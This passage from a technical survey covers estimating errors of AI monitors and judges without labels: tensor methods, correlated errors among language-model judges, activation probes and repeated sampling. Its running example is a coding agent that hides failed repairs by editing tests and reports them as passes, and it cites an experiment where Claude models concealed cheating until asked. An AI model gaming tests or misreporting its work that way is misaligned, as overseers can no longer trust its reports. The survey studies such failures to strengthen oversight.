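*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extended this approach to models that give each possible label a score. A model's *loss* on an item is a number that grows as its prediction gets worse, and its *risk* is its average loss. Steinhardt and Liang wanted to estimate the risk on new, unlabelled data, even if those data are very different from the training data.

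They assume that the input $x$ splits into three views, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which are conditionally independent once we know the label $y$. The loss must also split into parts:

$$L = A(x)-f_1(x_1,y)-f_2(x_2,y)-f_3(x_3,y).$$

Here $f_v$ is the score that view $v$ gives to a label. The term $A$ depends only on the input, so anyone can average it without labels. The average score that the views give the true label remains unknown.

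For each view, Steinhardt and Liang define a table $M_v$. Its entry $(M_v)_{ij}$ is the average score that the view gives to label $i$ when the true label is $j$. If $\pi_j$ is the share of items with true label $j$, the risk is

$$R = E[A]-\sum_j \pi_j\big[(M_1)_{jj}+(M_2)_{jj}+(M_3)_{jj}\big].$$

The tables and shares are hidden, but they determine averages that we can measure. Take the score that the first view gives to label $p$, the second to label $q$ and the third to label $r$. Multiply the three scores and average the result over the unlabelled data. Under conditional independence, this average must equal

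$$T_{pqr}=\sum_j \pi_j\,(M_1)_{pj}\,(M_2)_{qj}\,(M_3)_{rj}.$$

Averages like this are called *moments*. Steinhardt and Liang also use the averages of single scores and of pairs, and look for the tables and shares that reproduce all of these averages.

With $k$ labels, the values of $T$ fill a $k \times k \times k$ block, or *tensor*. The equation expresses the tensor as a sum of $k$ simple blocks, one for each true label, and *tensor decomposition* recovers those blocks. Two views would supply only a $k \times k$ table, which can usually be split into such a sum in many ways. Steinhardt and Liang note that two views therefore cannot identify the risk exactly but may give an upper limit on it.

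The swapped-label problem remains, because the decomposition doesn't identify which label each block belongs to. Steinhardt and Liang choose the matching that gives the lowest risk and call the result the *optimistic risk*. It equals the true risk if the model's scores are aligned with the right labels on average.

Steinhardt and Liang also allow for labels too coarse to make the views independent, such as the digit 4, which people write in several ways. They add a hidden *mediating variable* that divides each label into subclasses, and require independence only within a subclass. In the coding example, "fails" could divide into failures the agent admits and failures it hides by editing a test. But the method can separate subclasses only if each view's average scores differ between them. The report and the log both show a pass whether the agent succeeded or hid a failure, so more data would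 not separate the two.

### What a rare class costs

Steinhardt and Liang proved that the number of items needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and with the number of labels. In practice, it grows roughly with the cube of the number of labels. It also grows as the rarest class gets rarer, because an overseer has to wait longer to see an example. If the views' scores barely differ between two classes, the number becomes very large, and if they don't differ at all, no amount of data is enough.

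Rarity matters for deception, which may occur in only a small share of cases. A formula that Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, use gives a sense of the cost. It concerns the covariance of two views, which measures how far their verdicts vary together beyond what their overall rates of "yes" would predict. If the views are conditionally independent,

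$$r_{12}=(1-b^2)(\psi_1+\eta_1-1)(\psi_2+\eta_2-1),$$

where $\psi$ is the share of true positives a view catches, $\eta$ is the share of true negatives it passes, and $b$ is the difference between the two classes' shares of the data.

Suppose two views each correctly classify 90% of dishonest reports and 90% of honest ones. If half of all reports are dishonest, $b$ is 0 and the covariance is 0.64. If one in 1,000 is dishonest, $1-b^2$ is about 0.004 and the covariance falls to about 0.0026. An overseer would need about 150 reports to estimate the covariance with a standard error of a tenth of its size in the first case, and about two million in the second. In the second case, even a slight tendency for both views to raise false alarms on the same honest reports could add more than 0.0026 to the covariance.

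Steinhardt and Liang tested their method on images of handwritten digits built to satisfy the three-view assumption. Each image combined three random images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then dimmed parts of the test images by varying amounts. The method estimated the model's risk accurately across the range without labels. This shows that the calculation works when the assumption holds, but not how often real data satisfy it. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their method, and leave open whether anyone can estimate the risk when the views are partly dependent.

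### A proposal for AI safety

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that defined scalable oversight, proposed methods of this kind for models used in unfamiliar conditions. A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings may do badly on noisy ones and still be confident. One common way to predict its performance assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. Nobody can test that assumption without labels, so it can be wrong without anyone noticing.

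The paper suggested estimating the error from unlabelled data instead, by assuming that certain errors are conditionally independent. This could work even when the model is useless, because the method only has to report that the error is large. The paper argued that such assumptions are usually easier to test, but left open whether methods that rely on them could handle complex situations.

However, three yes-or-no views leave no spare data for testing the assumption. The proposal also addressed accidents under new conditions. Deception is harder because a deceptive model has an incentive to make several of its views wrong about the same item.

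### Looking for dependence without labels

A fourth view can reveal some shared errors. If we add a view to the earlier example that is 75% accurate and errs independently, then $a_4=0.5$, $c_{14}=0.40$, $c_{24}=0.30$ and $c_{34}=0.20$. When all four views err independently, the products $c_{12}c_{34}$, $c_{13}c_{24}$ and $c_{14}c_{23}$ each equal $a_1a_2a_3a_4$, or 0.096. If the first two views share errors and $c_{12}$ rises to 0.60, the first product becomes 0.12 and the others stay at 0.096. The mismatch shows that the views don't all err independently. The shared errors could be between views 1 and 2 or between views 3 and 4, and four views aren't enough to tell which.

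With more views, Jaffe and colleagues can narrow this down. For each pair of classifiers, they compare such products of covariances and add up the mismatches. A high total suggests that the pair shares errors. They then group the classifiers and assume that each group has a hidden "teacher" whose verdicts its members copy imperfectly. In this model, the teachers err independently of one another, but classifiers with the same teacher repeat its mistakes.

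Jaffe and colleagues tried this on classifiers that laboratories around the world had built for a competition to detect cancer mutations. One data set had 124 classifiers. Pairs with high scores were reliably found to be strongly dependent when checked against the labels. On three data sets, their method's combined predictions had errors of 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%, averaged over the two classes. A method that assumed independence had errors of 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3%, and a majority vote had 2.8%, 4.0% and 4.3%. Physicists still use the approach, for instance in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026).

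The approach cannot detect when all the views follow one teacher instead of the truth. Jaffe and colleagues note that the data would look the same if the views were independent and the teacher were the truth. For views of a single language model, the teacher might be a false belief that the model holds. The estimated accuracies would then measure how closely each view matches that belief, and would not show that the belief is wrong.

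Language models that judge other models' outputs may also share errors in ways that don't fit into clear groups. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes the risk to shared training data and model families. *CARE* (2026) shows that estimates become biased if they treat the true quality of an answer as the only hidden influence on the judges' scores. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that statistical models that sort judges into groups can miss the main correlations, and represents the links between judges directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a majority vote on one test with highly correlated judges.

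### An alarm that uses only counts

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, makes no assumption about how errors arise. Two graders who disagree can't both be perfect, and he extends this reasoning to lower standards. An overseer chooses a minimum accuracy that every grader must reach on every label. A program then checks every possible combination of label counts in the answer key. If no combination would let all the graders meet the standard, an alarm goes off. The alarm is never false, provided that each item has a right answer.

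His example comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders compare two language models' answers and choose *a*, *b* or a tie. One grader was GPT-4, and the other was the combined vote of the benchmark's authors. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, gives their paired verdicts on 25 comparisons:

| | GPT-4: *a* | GPT-4: *b* | GPT-4: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
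| **Authors: *a*** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **Authors: *b*** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Authors: tie** | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 4 | 18 | 3 | 25 |

A grader can't be right about more ties than it reported. GPT-4 reported three, so if the key contained seven, it would be right on at most 43% of them. For each label, the limit comes from the grader that used it less often, and is 4 for *a*, 10 for *b* and 3 for ties. If both graders have accuracy of at least $x$ on every label, the key can contain at most $4/x$ *a*'s, $10/x$ *b*'s and $3/x$ ties. These must cover all 25 comparisons, so $17/x$ must be at least 25, and $x$ can be at most 68%. Because the counts are whole numbers, the exact limit is two thirds, and the alarm goes off if the overseer requires more than that on every label.

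Corrada-Emmanuel puts the limit at 46%, but his own counts contradict this. Suppose that both graders are right on the 16 comparisons where they agree. Suppose also that the right answer to the nine disputes is *a* in the three where either grader chose *a*, *b* in five of the other six, and a tie in the last. The answer key then has 6 *a*'s, 15 *b*'s and 4 ties. The authors get 5 of the *a*'s, 10 of the *b*'s and all 4 ties right, and GPT-4 gets 4, 15 and 3 right. Both are at least two thirds right on every label, so an alarm set at 50% would not go off.

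The alarm would have missed real failures. Corrada-Emmanuel also had a key based on the votes of human experts. Against that key, the authors were right on only 25% of the *a*'s and GPT-4 on about 14% of the ties. The alarm doesn't go off because the counts alone can't rule out a key that would give them higher scores.

When the alarm goes off, it can't identify which grader is at fault, since that may depend on which possible answer key is correct. The problem may also be the test itself, if some questions have no right answer. Human experts on MT-Bench agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. The alarm also can't detect when graders agree on a wrong verdict, because an answer key that matches their shared verdicts would score them all as perfect. The coding agent's report and test log agree on all 200 repairs, so no standard, however strict, would set off the alarm.

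## How much do shared errors hide?

An overseer who has labels for a test set can count the errors that agreement hides. Suppose two views judge a set of claims that are all false. View 1 wrongly accepts a share $p_1$ of them and view 2 a share $p_2$. The false-agreement rate, FA, is the share that both accept. Gorbett and colleagues write it as

$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

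The product $p_1p_2$ is the overlap we would expect if the errors were independent, and the rest is the overlap added by their correlation. Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two views' errors, with each claim scored 1 if the view gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The formula holds for any two views because it rearranges the definition of correlation.

The error rates alone limit how large or small the overlap can be. FA is at most the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$, because two views can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. It is also at least $p_1+p_2-1$, so some overlap is unavoidable if the error rates add up to more than 100%. For example, if two views each accept 70% of false claims, at least 40% of false claims are accepted by both.

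*Coverage* is the share of the more accurate view's errors that the other view exposes by disagreeing:

$$C = 1-\frac{\text{FA}}{\min(p_1,p_2)}.$$

Suppose the error rates are 10% and 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the better view accepts 50, and the correlation determines how many of those the other view exposes:

| Error correlation ρ | Both accept | Exposed by disagreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
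| 0 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 38 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 12 | 25% |
| 0.69 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 multiplies the hidden errors by five. Coverage reaches zero at a correlation of 0.69, rather than 1, because two views with different error rates can't be wrong on exactly the same claims. When the error rates are equal, the formula simplifies to $C=(1-p)(1-\rho)$.

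The coding agent example shows why ρ is hard to interpret without the error rates. Of the 100 failed repairs, the agent's report passes 30 and the fresh context passes 3, all of them among those 30. ρ is only about 0.27, but that is the highest these error rates allow, so coverage is zero. Disagreement exposes 27 of the report's errors, as many as an overseer would have caught by trusting the fresh context alone. It exposes none of the fresh context's errors.

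### Programs that failed together

The classic warning against assuming independent errors comes from software engineering. In *N-version programming*, separate programmers write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the most common output, provided a majority of them produce it. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and treating the outputs as correct wherever they matched.

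Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

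Every program was right on more than 99% of the inputs, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. Programs that fail together can still produce different wrong outputs, so comparing their outputs might have caught some of these cases.

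About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong results at limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Alternatively, compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. Something similar could happen to language models if developers train away only the mistakes that their tests detect.

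Knight and Leveson tested short programs that all solved one problem, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Its supporters still objected, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

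### Mistakes that language models have in common

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a different leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did pairs of accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

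Shared errors affect models that grade other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy produces by itself. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, is

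$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement observed and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so two models that are wrong in different ways don't count as similar. Across 130 models, similarity between developers rose with capability. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged.

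Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation $\bar\rho$, a standard estimate of how many independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent. The labels were the majority views of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the judges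 to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates that ten small judges provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. It also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

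Pairing a strong judge with a small one lowers the correlation but makes disagreement much more common. On the same test, six strong judges averaged 89% accuracy and a correlation of 0.44 with one another. Five small judges averaged 66% accuracy and a correlation of only 0.07 with the strong ones. Under the formulas above, these averages imply that a second strong judge would expose about 50% of a strong judge's errors, and a small judge about 57%. But two strong judges would disagree on 11% of items, while a strong and a small judge would disagree on 35%, mostly because the small judge would be wrong.

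With three or more models, the pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as would happen if their errors were independent. All three might fail together on the same quarter, with each failing alone on a different one of the remaining quarters. Or a different pair might fail on each of three quarters, in which case all three never fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the joint failure rate directly for 67 models. All of them failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, so no vote or selection among their answers could have got those 17 right. That is a rate of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

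Some evidence suggests that strong models' errors are largely separate. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three strong verifiers' sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. These figures don't establish that the errors are independent, however. If overlap means the errors two verifiers share as a fraction of all the errors either one makes, independent verifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%. The figures do show that strong models are not interchangeable. GPT-5.4, for instance, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements.

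### Reading activations instead of answers

Two models could give the same wrong answer but have different activations, so reading the activations might reveal errors that can't be seen by comparing answers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets: short factual statements (Geometry of Truth), answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), questions about a passage (BoolQ), inferences from one text to another (RTE), and the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB). This gave 498 combinations, each with two models and one dataset.

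For each claim, they recorded the probability a model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and the verdicts of two kinds of linear probe. One was a logistic regression. The other, a *mass-mean* probe, uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims. Taken at face value, pairs of answers reached 30.2% false agreement, but mainly because the models said "Yes" too often. Gorbett and colleagues therefore moved each model's threshold until its answers accepted as many claims as the probe did:

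| Pairs compared | False agreement | Expected from error rates | Added by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, matched to mass-mean probes | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Mass-mean probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Answers, matched to logistic probes | 14.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Logistic probes | 8.8% | 4.6% | 4.2% |

The probes shared fewer errors than the answers did because they made fewer overall. Correlation added about four percentage points to the rate of shared errors in every row, and ρ was 0.28 for mass-mean probes against 0.25 for the matched answers. Gorbett and colleagues also gave the probes an advantage by training them, but not the models, on labelled claims. Most of the gain came on TruthfulQA and RTE. On TruthfulQA, mass-mean probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2%. They made no clear difference on Geometry of Truth and did slightly worse than answers on BoolQ.

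Disagreement between two probes on different models exposed an average of 43% of the better probe's errors with mass-mean probes and 39% with logistic ones. On the remaining errors, both probes gave the same wrong answer.

Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With mass-mean probes, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn much more from testing a pair than from checking which families its models belong to. Picking the pair with the least correlated errors can even be counterproductive, because weak models often have less correlated errors. On Geometry of Truth, the least correlated pair had 4.9%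 false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

### Contradictions that two models share

All these figures depend on labels. Gorbett and colleagues extended the consistency check to two models to get a lower bound on the false-agreement rate without labels. If both models accept a claim and its opposite, they share an error. The fraction of claim pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*.

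Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *shared flip*. The verdicts in a shared flip are consistent, so no contradiction check can distinguish them from two correct verdicts.

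The floor catches most shared errors when models tend to answer "Yes" to everything. For answers at the models' own thresholds, it caught 71–98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. After Gorbett and colleagues removed the bias towards "Yes", it caught 30–78%. For mass-mean probes on BoolQ, it caught 5%, and shared flips made up 73% of the false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues had trained those probes on both claims of each pair, which teaches a probe to be consistent. When they used one claim from each pair instead, the floor caught 20%.

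Gorbett and colleagues proved that unlabelled verdicts can't raise the floor without further assumptions. If we swap which claim in a pair is true, the models' verdicts stay the same, but a shared flip becomes a correct agreement. The only guaranteed upper limit is the share of pairs in which both models accept a common claim, which is usually far too high to be useful. The floor is valid only if each pair contains exactly one true claim. An overseer who asks a language model to write the opposites could accidentally break that condition.

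Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate the lower of two models' error rates, which should be a ceiling on false agreement. On IMDB, the actual false agreement exceeded this estimate for 51 of 78 pairs of answers and 53 of 78 pairs of mass-mean probes.

### Searching the claims that both accept

The floor can show that shared errors exist, but it doesn't identify which claims are shared flips. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on both models' activations to rank the claims that both probes accepted from most to least suspicious. They then asked what a reviewer would find by checking the top 10%.

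When the detector was trained on the same dataset, 31–48% of the reviewed claims were false agreements, compared with 5–18% in a random sample. On Geometry of Truth, the reviewed claims included 78% of all false agreements. These figures are for mass-mean probes and exclude RTE, which had too few cases.

A detector trained on the other four datasets found only 11–39% of the false agreements with the same budget. On TruthfulQA, 40% of the claims it flagged were false agreements, barely above the 36% in a random sample. In 67 of 428 cases, its ranking was worse than chance.

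A simpler score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It ranks claims by how close the less certain probe was to its threshold. Among the top 10% of claims, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% overall.

A detector that used the activations of two models did no better than one that used only the better model's. Logistic probes trained only to recognise truth did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.90. An overseer with limited time may therefore gain more from improving one probe than from adding another model.

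### Two views of one model

Most of these measurements compare different models. Views of a single model could share even more errors, for at least three reasons. They depend on the same weights, so a false fact stored there can affect the answer, the written reasoning and the activations together. They are also shaped by the same training data, including any widespread misconceptions in it. Finally, a probe can learn mistakes from its labels. If the labelers believe a myth that the model also repeats, the probe learns to classify it as true. If a developer uses the model's own answers as labels, the probe learns to predict those answers, including the wrong ones.

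Gorbett and colleagues checked a small part of the labelling problem by training two models' probes on separate halves of the data. The correlation between the probes' errors fell by 0.04 for logistic probes and did not fall for mass-mean probes. This test can detect shared errors caused by chance features of a particular sample, but not those caused by a misconception that runs through all the labels.

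On the other hand, a second view from the same model can be based on different evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways a model can improve on its own work when checking it. The model can compare several of its attempts, concentrate on one claim, or look up a source it didn't consult before. The check then depends on new information, even though it uses the same weights.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring shared error between two views of one model. Six models answered questions about medical images, then judged proposed answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had produced them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the judge's own, after adjusting for how lenient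 each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. For example, a model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

When the models solved the question again without seeing their wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time, so deference to an earlier answer doesn't fully explain the repetition. Solving the question again would have exposed only about a fifth of the errors. A narrower check worked somewhat better. The model compared its two conflicting answers, identified a visual detail that would decide between them, and looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 24% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones. These figures may not carry over to other tasks, because all six models were small open models and Jin and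 colleagues found false acceptance much higher on medical images than on general ones.

In mathematics, it is harder to tell whether a model is especially bad at catching its own errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's. Strong models may make errors that are hard for anyone to catch. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviews of AI output by the same model and by other models. About 25% of the errors reported by same-model reviewers were real, against 28% for other models. The difference in severity was larger, with reviewers rating 55% of the real errors as critical or major in same-model reviews and 70% in reviews by other models.

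The results for different prompts are mixed. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were five models, each with two prompts. The correlation between one model's errors under its two prompts was 0.08 lower than the correlation between different models' errors on one dataset, and 0.19 higher on another. When two copies of a model differed only in the random seed used in training, their errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned different reasoning strategies to repeated attempts at competition maths to make the errors less correlated, but this did not work. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that repeated sampling can also miss an error, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found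 that majority voting made small models less accurate on most hard science problems.

There is less evidence on how often a model's answer and a probe on its own activations share errors. In an artificial task from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one. That figure may overstate what an overseer could catch, because the researchers trained the probe specifically on trials where the model had failed, and an overseer wouldn't know in advance which those were. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that two probes in one model, one for the model's verdict on an answer and one for how reliably it knew the topic, read almost unrelated directions in the activations. Their errors could still be correlated, because one false fact can affect both directions.

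Gorbett and colleagues recorded each model's answer and a probe's verdict on the same claims, but compared them only by AUROC. On the TruthfulQA claims where models were most confident, 39% of their answers were wrong, and probes ranked true claims above false ones better than the models' own confidence did. The probes' advantage on confident claims was usually small on IMDB, BoolQ and RTE. AUROC doesn't measure how often the answer and the probe accept the same false claim, and none of these studies reports error correlation or coverage for the answer and probe on ordinary claims.

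Anyone with labelled claims and access to the activations could measure coverage by counting the false claims that the answer accepts, that the probe accepts, and that both accept. The test set would need to be large. If the better view is wrong on 5% of 1,000 false claims, coverage depends on only 50 errors, and an estimate of 51% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

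## Do repeated samples and rephrased questions expose mistakes?

Most people who use a language model can't read its activations, and many have no labels either. They can still repeat a question, ask a related one, or ask the model whether its earlier answer was right. These checks require only extra queries.

### Asking the same question again

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model that knows a subject will give similar accounts of it each time, while details it has made up will vary. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and drew 20 extra versions of each. Their most accurate method checks one sentence of the original passage at a time:

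1. Show a language model the sentence and one of the extra versions, and ask whether that version supports the sentence.
2. Score "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1.
3. Do the same with the other versions and average the scores. A sentence that scores near 1 is probably false.

Human annotators judged 73% of GPT-3's sentences at least partly wrong. The scores based on extra samples, averaged over each passage, had a correlation of 0.78 with the annotators' ratings. Scores based on the probabilities GPT-3 gave its own words reached at most 0.58. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the extra samples with real Wikipedia text, the correlation rose only to 0.86, so the model's own samples provided much of the benefit of a reference text.

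Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Sort them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
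3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

In the simplest version, $p_i$ is the share of the answers in group $i$, and the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

One of their questions asks for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. A model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that six of ten samples name G12C, three name G12D and one names some other protein. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to 0.90. Other sets of ten would give:

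| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten G12C (right) | 0 |
| Nine G12C, one G12D | 0.33 |
| Six G12C, three G12D, one other | 0.90 |
| Ten different targets | 2.30 |
| Ten G12D (wrong) | 0 |

Wording makes no difference to the score. Ten differently worded sentences that all name G12C form one group and score 0, whereas an entropy computed over exact wordings would be 2.30. But the score doesn't show which answer is right. If six samples named G12D and three named G12C, the score would still be 0.90, and ten samples that agree on a wrong answer score the same as ten that agree on the right one.

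Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy over wordings, asking the model whether its answer was true, and a classifier trained on its activations all scored about 0.69 or 0.70. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, with at most 70 billion parameters, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The step that groups answers by meaning also caused some false alarms, such as when it treated a full date and the year alone as different meanings.

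If a model gives an alternative answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists this among the method's limitations. Another is that sorting answers into separate groups ignores how similar two meanings are. Newer variants use degrees of similarity instead of groups, and some add the probabilities of individual words. But according to the paper, false answers that a model gives consistently and confidently are still difficult to identify.

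Another problem with long answers is that one false claim can lead to more. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of unsupported claims in text from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, and there were nearly four times as many later claims. Once a model writes something false, its next words build on it, and its uncertainty soon falls again. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was, by a factor of 1.7 in the largest model and 1.1 in the smallest.

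### Errors that more samples can't expose

Repeated samples make a poor second view because only the random draw changes and their grounding stays the same.

For any one question, the draws are independent of each other, but across questions they lack the conditional independence that co-training assumes. If the first sample is wrong, the question is probably one that this model tends to get wrong, so the second sample is more likely to be wrong too. We can work out how much more likely. Let $q$ be the chance that a sample is wrong on a given yes-or-no question, and $\bar q$ its average over all the questions. The error correlation between two samples is then

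$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\bar q(1-\bar q)}.$$

It is zero only if every question is equally risky. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model always gets 75 right, always gets 15 wrong, and guesses on the other 10 with a 50% chance of being right. Its error rate is 20%, and ρ is 0.84. On average, a second sample exposes 2.5 of the 20 errors, a coverage of 12.5%. With many more samples, coverage approaches 25%, because they eventually expose every error on the 10 questions where the model guesses but none on the 15 it always gets wrong.

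The coding agent's report probably belongs with those 15. If a developer has the agent write its closing report ten times from the same transcript, all ten depend on the same edited test. In Ghosh's experiment, two Claude models did not mention their cheating until Ghosh asked for a final report, and more samples of their earlier output would probably have left it out too.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. For each question, they compared the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word with 15 randomly sampled answers. They call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers mean the same thing. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent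 errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore fails to expose a larger share of the errors in larger models.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on four models and two datasets. The table gives the range of AUROCs:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
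| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The fall in the first row follows largely from the definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree, so its semantic entropy is at or near zero, and any right answer whose samples vary will look more suspicious. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples. Those methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that the model's confidence and activations are closer to what they would be for a right answer. The probe still did much better than guessing.

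To improve on this, Tan and colleagues added a second model. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its activations gives the answer a second error score. The combined score is

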